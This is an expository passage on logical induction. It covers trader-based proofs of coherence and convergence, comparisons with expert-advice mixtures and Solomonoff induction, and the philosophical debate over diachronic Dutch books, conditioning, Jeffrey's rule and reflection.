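A limit of one share is enough for a trader that deals in a single sentence. Other proofs need a trader that makes a new investment every day, and some of those investments may take a long time to pay off. In an example from the paper's appendix, a trader spends $1 every day on shares that it is certain to sell for $2, but it cannot sell what it bought on day n until day 4n. By day 1,000 it has spent $1,000 and received only $500 from selling its first 250 purchases. Its debt keeps growing, even though every investment is profitable.

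Garrabrant and colleagues solve this problem with a general lemma. The lemma states that the sizes of a trader's investments against a logical inductor must shrink to zero if the investments meet three conditions. One efficient method must be able to generate the whole endless series of them. Each investment must eventually gain at least a fixed fraction, say 5 cents per share traded, in every world consistent with the theory. The trader must also be able to calculate an investment's total size from the prices on the day it begins.

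The trader in the proof scales down each new investment so that its open investments never involve more than one share in total. It counts an investment as open until almost all of its trading is over and it has made a profit in every plausible world. Like the trader in χ<sub>n</sub>, it can spread a slow check over many days, and the investment counts as open in the meantime. Open investments can never put the trader more than $1 in debt, and each closed one adds to its gains. Those gains would have no upper limit if the investments did not shrink.

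In the example, a cautious trader would buy on day 1, sell on day 4, buy again the same day, and sell on day 16. After its tenth sale, on day 1,048,576, it would be $10 ahead and would never have owed more than $1.

The lemma also gives a shorter proof of convergence. It implies that in a logical inductor's market, shares cannot keep selling for well below a price they are sure to reach later. If a share's price rose above 60 cents infinitely often, 40 cents would always be well below a price it was sure to reach later, so the price could fall that low only finitely often.

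### Four traders for coherence

Garrabrant and colleagues next prove three facts about the limits:

- If the theory proves φ, then P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) = 1.
- If the theory disproves φ, then P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) = 0.
- If the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P<sub>∞</sub>(φ or ψ) = P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) + P<sub>∞</sub>(ψ).

The equation for sums can fail in two directions, so the proof uses four traders. Each repeats one order every day:

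| Failure in the limit | Daily order |
|---|---|
| a theorem φ costs less than $1 | buy φ |
| a disprovable sentence φ costs more than zero | sell φ |
| "φ or ψ" costs less than φ and ψ together | buy "φ or ψ", sell φ, sell ψ |
| "φ or ψ" costs more than φ and ψ together | buy φ, buy ψ, sell "φ or ψ" |

Convergence makes these traders simple. If a theorem's price converged to 90 cents, it would eventually stay below 95 cents, so the trader would not have to watch for low prices. The trader also waits until the theorem is true in every plausible world. This happens once the sentences in the database force the theorem to be true by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", even if the database does not list the theorem itself. A finite number of published sentences is enough, so the wait is finite.

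Let s be the later of these two days. The trader has s written into its program as a constant. It places no orders up to day s and then buys one share a day. A constant order has no jumps, and comparing n with s takes very few steps. Every purchase gains more than 5 cents in every plausible world from the moment the trader makes it. The trader's net worth is never below zero and exceeds 5(n − s) cents on any day n after s, so it exploits the market.

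Suppose φ and ψ are each independent of the theory, the theory proves that they are not both true, and the limiting prices are 30 cents for φ, 40 cents for ψ and 60 cents for "φ or ψ". The trader buys one share of "φ or ψ" and sells one share each of φ and ψ. At the limiting prices, it receives 70 cents and pays 60.

| φ | ψ | Value of the shares | Result with the cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | $1 − $1 = 0 | gains 10 cents |
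| false | true | $1 − $1 = 0 | gains 10 cents |
| false | false | 0 | gains 10 cents |
| true | true | $1 − $2 = −$1 | loses 90 cents |

The last row shows why the trader has to wait. Until the database rules out worlds in which both sentences are true, each trade adds 90 cents to the possible loss. Afterwards, each trade gains 10 cents in all the remaining worlds, though none of the three shares will ever pay out. If each actual price is within a cent of its limit, the gain is at least 7 cents, and a thousand days of trading bring in at least $70.

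In their 2017 summary, Garrabrant and colleagues liken this proof to the standard Dutch book arguments. The traders place the same orders a classical bookie would place against prices that break the laws of probability, but they do so every day once the published theorems guarantee the profit, and not before.

Prices can satisfy the other two conditions and still violate the sum condition. The paper mentions an easy way to give probability 1 in the limit to all theorems and nothing else, which is to price every sentence at zero, search through all proofs, and raise each theorem to $1 on finding its proof. These prices also give every disprovable sentence a limit of zero. But if φ is independent, both φ and not-φ stay at zero forever, while "φ or not-φ" goes to $1. A trader can then take the first two shares for nothing and sell the third for $1, gaining $1 a day.

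Other familiar laws follow from the three conditions. Since "φ or not-φ" is a theorem and its two parts exclude each other, the limits for φ and not-φ add up to 1. If φ provably implies ψ, then φ and not-ψ exclude each other, so

P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) + 1 − P<sub>∞</sub>(ψ) = P<sub>∞</sub>(φ or not-ψ) ≤ 1

and the limit for φ is no higher than the limit for ψ. Two provably equivalent sentences have the same limit.

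### A distribution over complete theories

Each of the three conditions concerns only one or two sentences. Gaifman proved in 1964 that together they guarantee that all the limiting prices come from a single probability distribution over the complete consistent theories that extend the original theory. A complete theory contains either φ or not-φ for every sentence φ. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many complete consistent extensions, because they can settle its independent sentences in different ways. The limiting price of φ is the probability that a theory drawn from this distribution contains φ.

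We can picture the distribution as a branching tree. Suppose the limit for A is 60 cents and the limit for "A and B" is 25 cents. "A and B" and "A and not-B" exclude each other, and together they are equivalent to A, so the limit for "A and not-B" must be 35 cents. The branch for A, with weight 60%, therefore splits into branches with weights 25% and 35%. A third sentence splits each of these again, and the splitting continues through a list of all sentences. At each split, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the branch they came from. Each infinite path of consistent choices gives a complete theory, and the weights along the way determine the distribution over these paths.

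This result is the paper's justification for reading a logical inductor's prices as probabilities. Even when a sentence is independent, and so can be neither proved nor disproved, its limiting price is the total probability of the complete theories in which it holds.

### Incoherence on every day

LIA's prices are not coherent on any day, although their limits are. Each day, LIA gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences and prices the rest at zero. The rest include infinitely many theorems and infinitely many pairs of a sentence and its negation. The price of each theorem still approaches $1 over time.

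The criterion also doesn't constrain the prices on any single day. A logical inductor remains one even if all its prices for day 1,000 are changed to $1, so that Goldbach's conjecture and its negation each cost $1 that day. If an efficient trader exploited the altered market, another efficient trader could store the altered prices as constants in its program and place the same orders in the original market on every other day. Omitting one day's trades changes net worth by only a bounded amount, so the second trader would exploit the original market, which no efficient trader can do.

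Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that, for any theory that can describe computations, no program can bound how long convergence takes. Such a program would take a sentence and a margin, such as 1 cent, and give a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem.

With the timetable, we could test any sentence by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof. The other would try smaller and smaller margins and look for a day after the deadline when the price was still outside the margin. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, since otherwise a trader could exploit the market by selling more and more shares as the price approached $1. The price would then still be outside some margin after the deadline, and the second search would succeed. Together, the searches would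 sort all sentences into theorems and non-theorems, which no program can do.

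## Comparison with expert advice and universal dominance

LIA combines many traders into one list of prices. Two older theories address a similar problem, in which a forecaster combines the predictions of many others and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them. Both theories quantify how far the forecaster can fall short of the best, which the logical induction criterion does not.

### A mixture of experts

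Nick Littlestone, Manfred Warmuth and Vladimir Vovk developed the theory of prediction with expert advice around 1990, and Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi later wrote a standard textbook on it. In each round, N experts announce probabilities for an event, and the forecaster announces his own after hearing theirs. The events need not be random, and none of the experts need be good. If the loss is again ln(1/x) for a forecast that gave probability x to what happened, the forecaster can keep his total loss at most ln N above the best expert's over any number of rounds.

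The forecaster starts by giving each of the N experts a weight of 1/N. Before each event, he announces the weighted average of their forecasts. After the event, he multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add to 1.

Suppose Ann says every day that the chance of rain is 90%, and Bob always says 50%. It rains on three of the next four days:

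| Day | Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Forecast of rain | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 70% | rain |
| 2 | 64% | 36% | 76% | rain |
| 3 | 76% | 24% | 81% | dry |
| 4 | 39% | 61% | 66% | rain |

Ann loses half her weight on the dry day, and after the last day she is back to 54%. Over the four days, she gave the actual weather a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0729, and Bob gave it 0.0625. The forecaster gave it 0.0677, halfway between them. The total losses are 2.62 for Ann, 2.77 for Bob and 2.69 for the forecaster, who is 0.07 behind Ann. The theoretical limit on this gap is ln 2 = 0.69.

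The same averaging happens with any number of experts. If expert i gave the whole series of events probability q<sub>i</sub>, the forecaster gave it

(q<sub>1</sub> + … + q<sub>N</sub>)/N ≥ q<sub>best</sub>/N

and taking logarithms gives

L<sub>forecaster</sub> ≤ L<sub>best</sub> + ln N

The market of Kelly bettors has this guarantee too, with wealth in place of weight. The bound implies that after T events, the forecaster's average loss exceeds the best expert's by at most (ln N)/T. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 events, that is less than 0.0007.

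### Solomonoff's mixture of programs

Ray Solomonoff had already worked with infinitely many hypotheses in 1964. In his theory the events are the bits of an infinite sequence, and a hypothesis is a program for calculating the probability of each next bit. An infinite list cannot have equal weights that add up to 1, so a hypothesis μ whose shortest description takes K(μ) bits gets a weight of 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>. Write M(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to a sequence beginning with the string x. Since μ contributes its share to the mixture,

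M(x) ≥ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> μ(x)

for every string x. Mathematicians say that M dominates μ when M(x) is always at least some fixed positive fraction of μ(x). By the same logarithms as before, M's total loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) ln 2.

For example, suppose a program with weight 2<sup>−100</sup> correctly predicts every bit of the sequence with certainty. Its loss is zero, so M's total loss over the infinite sequence is at most 100 ln 2, or about 69. M loses at least ln 2 whenever it gives the correct bit a probability of 50% or less, so this can happen at most 100 times. If the bits are instead random, with probabilities given by μ, the expected sum of the squared differences between M's forecasts and the true probabilities is at most K(μ) ln 2 / 2.

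These bounds limit the total error but not when it occurs. A short program can print a million zeros followed by ones forever, and M will predict badly when the ones begin.

No program can compute M. One reason is that no program can list exactly those programs that produce proper probabilities, since some of them run forever on certain inputs. As Kusum explains, Solomonoff's theory gets around this by also admitting "semimeasures", which can lose probability as a string grows:

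ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x)

A program can approximate M(x) from below by running more hypotheses for longer, but it cannot compute how far its current estimate is from M(x). M is a universal semimeasure, meaning that it dominates every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below.

### What a trader can do that an expert can't

TradingFirm weights its traders much as Solomonoff weighted hypotheses, and Garrabrant and colleagues regard LIA as a Solomonoff-style approach to logic. The main difference is that an expert in a mixture must give a probability for every event, while a trader can wait until it detects a mistake in the prices and needs no information about anything else.

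Suppose seven new sentences appear each day, and the theory proves that exactly three of them are true, but it is hard to tell which. If their prices add up to $3.50, a trader can sell one share of each and will owe exactly $3. An expert who knew only this rule would still have to give seven probabilities, perhaps 3/7 for each sentence. Other experts with some insight into the individual sentences would make better forecasts, even if their probabilities added up to 3.5. The mixture would move its weight to them, so the rule would lose its influence.

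In a logical inductor's market, prices can reflect both a rule relating several sentences and insight into individual ones. Suppose a fast program can write out seven sentences for each day n, and it is provable that exactly three of them are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sum of the seven prices on day n approaches $3 as n grows. Individual prices may still change as other traders find reasons to move them. The theorem also covers other linear relations between sentences, such as one being at least as probable as another, as long as the number of shares involved stays bounded.

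Expert advice also requires outcomes, because the forecaster can't change the experts' weights until he knows what happened. Regret guarantees can fail when outcomes arrive after unbounded delays, and independent sentences never have outcomes. The trader in the seven-sentence example doesn't need outcomes, because its 50-cent profit is certain once the published theorems imply that exactly three of the sentences are true.

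In exchange for this flexibility, a logical inductor gives up the known rate that an expert mixture has. The mixture's limit of (ln N)/T is known before the first forecast, but no program can compute a comparable rate for a logical inductor. LIA limits each trader's total gain, but this limit does not give a date by which the prices will have improved.

### Dominating the universal semimeasure

A logical inductor can also predict bits that have nothing to do with mathematics. To set this up, we add new symbols b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, b<sub>3</sub>, … to the language. Each is a sentence by itself, and the theory's axioms do not mention any of them. If b<sub>n</sub> means "the nth bit is 1", then the string 01101 corresponds to the sentence

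not-b<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>2</sub> and b<sub>3</sub> and not-b<sub>4</sub> and b<sub>5</sub>

Write P<sub>∞</sub>(x) for the limiting price of the sentence for string x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every logical inductor has a constant C > 0 such that, for every finite string x,

P<sub>∞</sub>(x) ≥ C · M(x)

The limiting prices dominate M, and through M every computable hypothesis. Forecasting with them would give a total loss at most ln(1/C) greater than M's. If C were 0.001, the difference would be at most about 6.9, but the proof doesn't give a value for C.

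The proof uses traders that look for strings priced low compared with their probability under M. They can't compute M, so they use an estimate that rises toward it from day to day. One such trader buys a string's sentence when its price is below a fiftieth of M's probability, and never spends more than $1 in total. If some string's price stays well below that level, the trader eventually spends at least 50 cents, on shares with an average payout of $25 or more under M. At least one sequence of bits must then pay at least that much. The theory places no constraints on the bits, so there is always a plausible world with that sequence.

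If no constant C worked, then for any target above $25, some strings would be priced low enough for a similar trader to pursue it. A single trader could then pursue all these targets, staking less on the larger ones, so that it risked only $1 in total while its possible gains had no limit. This trader would exploit the logical inductor's market, so some constant C must work.

A computable algorithm such as LIA can dominate M, which no program can compute, because the theorem is about limiting prices, and these are not computable either. On any given day, LIA prices all but finitely many strings at zero, so that day's prices do not dominate M. A program can compute better and better approximations to P<sub>∞</sub> but can't determine how close they are, so a forecaster who wanted the full guarantee would have to wait forever before predicting even the first bit.

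The domination is strict, meaning that M does not dominate P<sub>∞</sub> in return. For any constant C, however large, some string x has P<sub>∞</sub>(x) > C · M(x). To show this, Garrabrant and colleagues number all programs and consider sequences of bits that follow two rules:

- if program n stops and outputs 1, the nth bit is 1;
- if program n stops and outputs 0, the nth bit is 0.

Suppose the nth bit of a sequence must be 0 if program n outputs 0, and 1 if program n outputs 1. The bit may be either value if program n does something else or never stops. No program can compute such a sequence, because another program could then look up the bit for its own number and output the opposite.

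A program can nevertheless list the rules' requirements by running all programs side by side and printing "b<sub>n</sub>" or "not-b<sub>n</sub>" whenever one of them outputs a bit. If a program can print a list of axioms and the list is consistent, a logical inductor gives positive probability to all the axioms being true together. The rules' requirements are consistent, so P<sub>∞</sub> gives positive probability to the set of sequences that follow the rules.

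M gives the sequences that follow the rules a total probability of zero. Suppose it gave them 10%. Some finite collection of opening strings would then cover all these sequences and have a total probability of at most 12%. To choose the nth bit, a program could approximate M from below until it had found 8% on continuations of those openings, then pick the value of the nth bit with more of that probability. That value would have at least 4%. If it broke the rules, at most 12 − 4 = 8% would be left for the sequences that follow them, but those have 10%. The program would therefore always pick an acceptable bit and so compute a sequence that follows the rules, which no program can do.

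M likewise gives zero probability to the set of all complete theories that extend Peano arithmetic. So coding sentences as bits and updating M on one more axiom each day is not enough to produce a good reasoner about arithmetic. The joint probability of the axioms so far would shrink to zero, and the updated probabilities might not be well-behaved.

### Any logical inductor as a market

A logical inductor other than LIA might find its prices in a completely different way, but a market of traders can still reproduce them.

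A market can settle at any logical inductor's prices every day if it contains every efficient trader, each with a budget and a weight, and a counterbalancing trader that takes the other side of their combined order at those prices. If the efficient traders together buy three shares of a sentence, the counterbalancing trader sells three, so all the orders cancel.

Without budgets, this argument would work for any prices. In the market that always charges 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2", the counterbalancing trader would lose 50 cents a day to a daily buyer once the theorem was published. A $10 budget would run out after 20 days, and any finite budget would eventually run out.

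Every efficient trader with a budget has a finite limit on its gains against a logical inductor. We can give the trader in position k a weight so small that its gains never add more than 2<sup>−k</sup> dollars to the total. The counterbalancing trader then never loses more than $1, so a budget of $2 lets it trade forever. Suitable weights always exist, but a program may be unable to find them.

This converse restricts logical inductors less than it may seem to. If the counterbalancing trader cancels the other traders' orders at every price, the market could settle at other prices just as well. The trader could rule out those prices by also buying any traded sentence priced below the logical inductor's price and selling any priced above it, but it would then need access to the prices that the market is supposed to produce. The argument shows that a suitable market exists but gives no new method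 of finding good prices.

### Rules that cover only part of the data

Suppose a sequence of bits comes in pairs, such as 00, 11, 11, 00, where the second bit always repeats the first. Someone who has noticed this but doesn't know how the first bits arise can't express that knowledge as one of Solomonoff's hypotheses, because a hypothesis must give probabilities for all the bits. If no program can generate the first bits, Solomonoff's mixture of hypotheses may not contain a correct one.

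Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that M can fail to learn such a pattern. Kusum describes their construction, which chooses the first bit of each pair based on M's forecasts. At infinitely many second bits, M's probability for the correct bit stays below a fixed level under 100%. They also showed that M does learn such patterns if one rescales its probabilities for 0 and 1 to add up to 1.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses a market to learn partial rules. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences, so it contains every mixture of its members. For example, if bits come in pairs, one model contains every distribution in which the second bit of each pair always repeats the first, whatever the first bits do. Kosoy proves that a single forecaster can learn any countable list of incomplete models that satisfy a technical condition.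 With probability 1, its forecasts converge to every model on the list that contains the true distribution. In the example, its probability that a pair will match approaches 100%, both for the next pair and for the pair any fixed number of places ahead.

The forecaster chooses its forecasts to limit the profits of a collection of gamblers, much as LIA sets prices to limit its traders' profits. For every incomplete model, the collection includes gamblers that profit on average if the model is true and the forecasts violate it.

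One of Kosoy's examples is a noisy sensor that reports 0, 1 or 2. It picks its report at random 30% of the time, so each report has a probability of at least 10%, whatever the sensor is measuring. A gambler can buy shares in any report priced below 10 cents. At 5 cents, the gambler gains at least 5 cents a share on average, so the forecaster can't keep setting prices this low.

Researchers in expert advice had already studied "sleeping experts", who may decline to forecast in some rounds. Sleeping experts can handle the rule about pairs if only the next bit matters. Incomplete models can also restrict a forecast without fixing it. For example, a model might require the next number from 0 to 3 to be odd without specifying whether it is 1 or 3. Kosoy's theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not address computing time.

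Kusum obtains a numerical bound for a narrower class of rules, using a reflective oracle. The predictor is a mixture of programs that may consult the oracle, and it belongs to the mixture itself, so other hypotheses can look up its forecasts. For pairs of matching bits, one hypothesis copies the predictor's forecast for every first bit and then predicts with certainty that the second will match. The two have the same loss on first bits, so dominance limits how much more the predictor loses on second bits. If the hypothesis has a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup>, the predictor's total loss on second bits is at most about 69.

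This hypothesis works much like a trader. It uses the current forecasts except where it corrects them, so it no longer needs its own forecast for everything.

The general theorem concerns computable rules that set a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next bit is 1. Let K be the length of the rule's shortest description, c a constant that doesn't depend on the rule, and d<sub>t</sub> the distance between the predictor's forecast for bit t and the permitted range. If the true distribution obeys the rule, Kusum proves that the expected value of

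d<sub>1</sub>² + d<sub>2</sub>² + d<sub>3</sub>² + …

is at most (K + c) ln 2 / 2. When K + c is 100, this is about 35, so the expected number of forecasts more than 10 percentage points outside the range is less than 3,500. No ordinary program can run this predictor, because it depends on the oracle.

The same technique gives a form of calibration on every sequence of bits. Kusum turns a betting strategy like Skeptic's into a hypothesis that shifts the predictor's forecasts slightly up or down within a chosen range. Dominance limits how much better the shifted forecasts can do, so the predictor's average error within the range tends to zero, provided that forecasts keep falling in the range and the range has smooth edges.

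The corresponding theorem for logical inductors is weaker. Garrabrant and colleagues prove in general only that the average error comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. They prove that it converges to zero when the sentences are spaced widely enough to compute whether each is true before the next one counts. Kusum's predictor needs no such spacing because it receives each bit before it forecasts the next.

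## Changing beliefs without conditioning

Solomonoff's mixture of programs revises its forecasts by conditioning, which most Bayesians regard as the only rational response to evidence. A person who learns E and nothing else should replace her old probability for A with her old probability for A given E:

P<sub>new</sub>(A) = P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

A logical inductor's prices need not change by conditioning. Whether that is a fault depends on the arguments for conditioning, the best known of which uses a Dutch book with bets spread over two days.

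### Selling at 50 cents and buying back at 60

Let T be "the barometer falls tonight" and S be "it rains tomorrow". With Talbott's numbers, a person gives T a probability of 20% and "S and T" a probability of 10%, so her probability for S given T is 50%. But she plans to raise her probability for S to 60% if the barometer falls.

The bookie uses a conditional bet, which he cancels if T turns out false. Her prices already imply a fair rate for this bet. If she buys a share of "S and T" for 10 cents and sells half a share of T for 10 cents, she pays nothing up front. She gains 50 cents if both sentences are true, loses 50 cents if only T is true, and breaks even if T is false. This is the same as buying S at 50 cents on condition that T is true.

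Before anyone reads the barometer, the bookie sells her a bet for 2 cents that pays 10 cents if T is true. He also buys a share of S from her for 50 cents, conditional on T. If the barometer falls, he sells her a share of S at her new price of 60 cents.

| Case | Bet on T | Conditional sale of S | Later purchase of S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T false | −2 cents | cancelled | none | −2 cents |
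| T and S true | +8 cents | −50 cents | +40 cents | −2 cents |
| T true, S false | +8 cents | +50 cents | −60 cents | −2 cents |

If the barometer falls, she sells S at 50 cents and buys it back at 60, losing 10 cents. The small bet on T pays her 10 cents only in that case, but it costs her 2 cents whether or not the barometer falls. If she planned to lower her probability for S to 40% instead, the bookie would reverse the two bets on S and keep the small bet on T.

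In *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis recalls writing the argument out in 1972 as a course handout. He thought it was well known but could not find it in print. Paul Teller published it in 1973 and credited Lewis.

The bookie must know in advance whether she will move too far or not far enough, or he cannot tell which side of the conditional bet to take. So the argument applies to a person who changes her beliefs by a rule the bookie knows. It also assumes a list of the things she might learn. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, stresses that the theorems behind such arguments need substantial assumptions about that list.

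Conditioning on what one learns can guarantee a loss when the possible lessons overlap. In a familiar puzzle, a host hides a prize in box A, B or C, each with probability 1/3, and then opens an empty box other than A. The contestant learns either that the prize is not in B or that it is not in C, and conditioning on either one raises her probability for A from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookie can therefore buy a share of A from her for 33⅓ cents before the box is opened and sell it back for 50 cents afterwards, so she is certain to lose 16⅔ cents.

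She mistakenly conditioned on "the prize is not in B" instead of "the host opened B". The two possible sentences about which box the host opened exclude each other, and if he chooses at random when both boxes are empty, conditioning on either leaves the probability that the prize is in A at 1/3. But she can condition on what he opened only if she knows beforehand what he might do and how likely each action is.

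Someone working on a mathematical problem can seldom write such a list. She may become more confident in a theorem after reading a failed proof, because one step suggested a better approach. In *Conditionalization, a new argument for*, Bas van Fraassen (1999) defends conditioning under special conditions. He finds these conditions in scientific experiments but considers them far from universal.

### Cloth by candlelight

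The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that experience can shift a person's probabilities without making any sentence certain, a view he called radical probabilism. In his best-known example, from his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, a man looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and gets the impression that it is green, but concedes that it might be blue or even violet.

| Colour | Probability before | Probability after | Chance that the cloth sells tomorrow, given the colour |
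|---|---|---|---|
| green | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| blue | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| violet | 40% | 5% | 80% |

Before he looks, the probability of a sale is 0.3 × 40% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.4 × 80% = 56%. Afterwards it is 0.7 × 40% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.05 × 80% = 42%. In general, if experience changes the probabilities of cases E<sub>1</sub>, …, E<sub>k</sub>, exactly one of which is true, Jeffrey's rule gives

P<sub>new</sub>(A) = P(A | E<sub>1</sub>) P<sub>new</sub>(E<sub>1</sub>) + … + P(A | E<sub>k</sub>) P<sub>new</sub>(E<sub>k</sub>)

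When one of the new probabilities is 1, the rule is ordinary conditioning. The rule assumes that looking at the cloth does not change the chance of a sale given each colour. That assumption would be wrong if the candle also revealed a tear.

The order of two looks can affect the result. Suppose two scraps probably come from the same bolt, with a 40% chance that both are green, a 40% chance that neither is, a 10% chance that only the first is, and a 10% chance that only the second is. A look at the first scrap raises its probability of being green from 50% to 60%, which raises the second scrap's probability from 50% to 56%. A look at the second scrap then raises its probability to 60%, which raises the first scrap's to 62.3%. If the looks came in the opposite order, the second scrap would end at 62.3% and the first at 60%.

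This happens because a look that raises a scrap's probability from 56% to 60% is weaker evidence than one that raises it from 50% to 60%. We can avoid the difficulty by describing each look by how much it multiplies the odds. Two looks that each multiply the odds by 1.5 leave both scraps at 65.6%, whichever comes first. The computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended this version, which doesn't require the evidence to be a sentence that already has a probability.

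Jeffrey also allowed changes that do not keep the conditional probabilities fixed. Applying his rule to a sufficiently detailed list of cases can produce any change except one that raises a probability from zero. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2006) defends Jeffrey's view against two objections. The first is that if probabilities are subjective, it is hard to see how some can be better than others. The second is that a decision theory built on his view would not tell anyone what to do.

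### Today's price for tomorrow's price

The statistician Michael Goldstein argued in 1983 that a person's present probability should equal her present expectation of her future probability:

P<sub>today</sub>(A) = E<sub>today</sub>[P<sub>tomorrow</sub>(A)]

Her probabilities therefore form a martingale from her own point of view. She may expect them to change, but the average change she expects is zero.

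Suppose she prices A at 50 cents today and thinks tomorrow's price is equally likely to be 50 or 70 cents. She would pay 60 cents for a contract that pays tomorrow's price of A. The bookie sells it to her for 60 cents and buys a share of A from her for 50. The next day he pays her the new price on the contract, and she pays him the same amount to buy back the share. She has lost 10 cents, whatever the new price is and whether or not A is true.

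This bookie doesn't need to know in advance how she will change her mind, because he can read the new price when she posts it. Working within Jeffrey's view, Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, derives the martingale property from coherence over time without assuming any model of how beliefs change. His approach needs further assumptions to derive the law about sums of probabilities at a single moment.

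Van Fraassen proposed a stronger condition in 1984, the principle of reflection:

P<sub>today</sub>(A | P<sub>tomorrow</sub>(A) = r) = r

If a reasoner supposes that her probability for A will be 70% tomorrow, she should give A a probability of 70% on that supposition. Averaging over the probabilities she might have tomorrow gives Goldstein's condition, which says that her probability today should equal the expected value of her probability tomorrow. But Goldstein's condition doesn't imply the first requirement. For example, she might think that her probability tomorrow is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, and that A has a 60% chance if it falls to 40% and a 40% chance if it rises to 60%. Her probability today is 50%, as Goldstein requires, yet she expects it to move in the wrong direction in both cases.

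Van Fraassen's Dutch book against her is the same as Lewis's, except that T is the sentence "tomorrow's price for A is 60 cents". The bookie buys a share of A from her at 40 cents, conditional on T, and charges her 10 cents for a bet that pays 20 cents if T is true. If tomorrow's price is 60 cents, he sells her a share of A at that price. She loses 10 cents whether or not T is true.

Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, objects that this bookie must read her degrees of belief without error. If her price rises to 60 cents but he misreads it, he never makes the final sale. If A then turns out to be false, she keeps the 40 cents from the conditional sale and gains 10 on the other bet, so she is 50 cents ahead. She may not know her own degrees of belief either. Rescorla's example is a defence lawyer who is nearly sure his client is guilty but talks himself into thinking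 he is unsure. Rescorla argues that once the bookie can make such mistakes, someone who conditions but violates reflection faces no sure loss, while someone who updates by another rule still does.

This objection has little force against using reflection to judge a market, because a market posts its prices. Another objection doesn't depend on the bookie. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would convince him to steer towards them. If he gave a probability of 1% to "it is safe to steer for the island" beforehand and expected to give it 99% while they sang, reflection would have told him to adopt 99% at once, but he did better to have his crew tie him to the mast. Van Fraassen (1995) remarks that most of his critics' examples resembled this story, and he defends a more general principle without relying on Dutch books. According to Rescorla, most philosophers still find reflection implausible.

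### Why a logical inductor's prices move

LIA's prices can change when new theorems are proved, but also when traders join the firm or run out of money. In the earlier example, the price rose from 70 to 80 cents once the 50-cent trader had used up its budget. The price of a sentence φ can make the same jump before any theorem bears on φ, if that trader loses its money on other sentences.

If φ were the only basic sentence in the language, conditioning could leave this price at 70 cents or move it to zero or $1, but could not move it to 80 cents. A richer language may contain a sentence ψ for which the probability of φ given ψ is 80%, but LIA searches for prices at which the remaining orders yield almost no gain, rather than for such a sentence.

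These changes still satisfy a version of Goldstein's condition. To state it, Garrabrant and colleagues define the market's expectation on day n of a quantity X between 0 and 1, such as a later price, as the average price of n sentences:

E<sub>n</sub>(X) = [P<sub>n</sub>("X > 0") + P<sub>n</sub>("X > 1/n") + … + P<sub>n</sub>("X > (n−1)/n")] / n

If the four prices on day 4 are $1, 90 cents, 50 cents and 20 cents, the expectation is their average, 0.65. Early prices may put high probabilities on several incompatible ranges at once, so the more obvious method of multiplying each range's probability by its value and adding the results could give an expectation above 1.

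Now take any sequence of sentences φ<sub>n</sub> that a program can write in polynomial time, and let f(n) be a later day, such as 2<sup>n</sup>, that a program can compute by the time it arrives. The theorem of no expected net update states that

P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) − E<sub>n</sub>("P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>)") → 0

The price of "the digit of pi at position 2<sup>n</sup> is a 7" should be about 10 cents on day n if no efficient method can guess the digit. By day 2<sup>n</sup> a polynomial-time program can compute the digit, so for large n the price will then be close to $0 or $1. The expected later price is about 0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $1 = 10 cents, the same as the price on day n.

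The argument resembles the one about the bookie's contract on tomorrow's price. On day f(n), a logical inductor's expectation of its own current price for φ<sub>n</sub> is nearly correct, so a share of φ<sub>n</sub> and a contract that pays that day's price of φ<sub>n</sub> cost nearly the same. If the prices of the two kept differing on day n, a trader could buy the cheaper one, sell the other, and close both positions at a profit on day f(n).

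Strict reflection fails for a logical inductor. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ<sub>n</sub> is false, so its probability given such a price should be zero, but strict reflection would require at least 50%. Reflection fails here because a high later price makes the sentence false and a low one makes it true, whereas in the story of Ulysses it fails because his later judgement is impaired.

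Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a smoothed condition, which they call self-trust. Let I be the continuous indicator that the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day f(n) will be above p. Apart from an error that tends to zero,

E<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub> × I) ≥ p × E<sub>n</sub>(I)

where φ<sub>n</sub> counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Roughly, on the supposition that the later price will exceed p, the present probability is at least p. For the self-referential sentences, the later prices come so close to 50 cents that the expected value of the indicator tends to zero, and the inequality holds.

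### Prices conditional on a sentence

Conditioning is still possible. Garrabrant and colleagues define the price of φ given ψ as P<sub>n</sub>(φ and ψ)/P<sub>n</sub>(ψ), capped at 1. The cap is needed because prices on a given day may be incoherent. If "φ and ψ" cost 12 cents and ψ cost 1 cent, the ratio would be 12.

"Logical Induction" proves that if a market is a logical inductor for a theory Γ, its prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor for Γ with ψ as an extra axiom. Roughly, this is because a trader who could exploit the conditional prices could place equivalent orders in the original market, trading shares of "φ and ψ" against shares of ψ. These orders would neither gain nor lose money in worlds where ψ is false, and would gain without limit in worlds where ψ is true.

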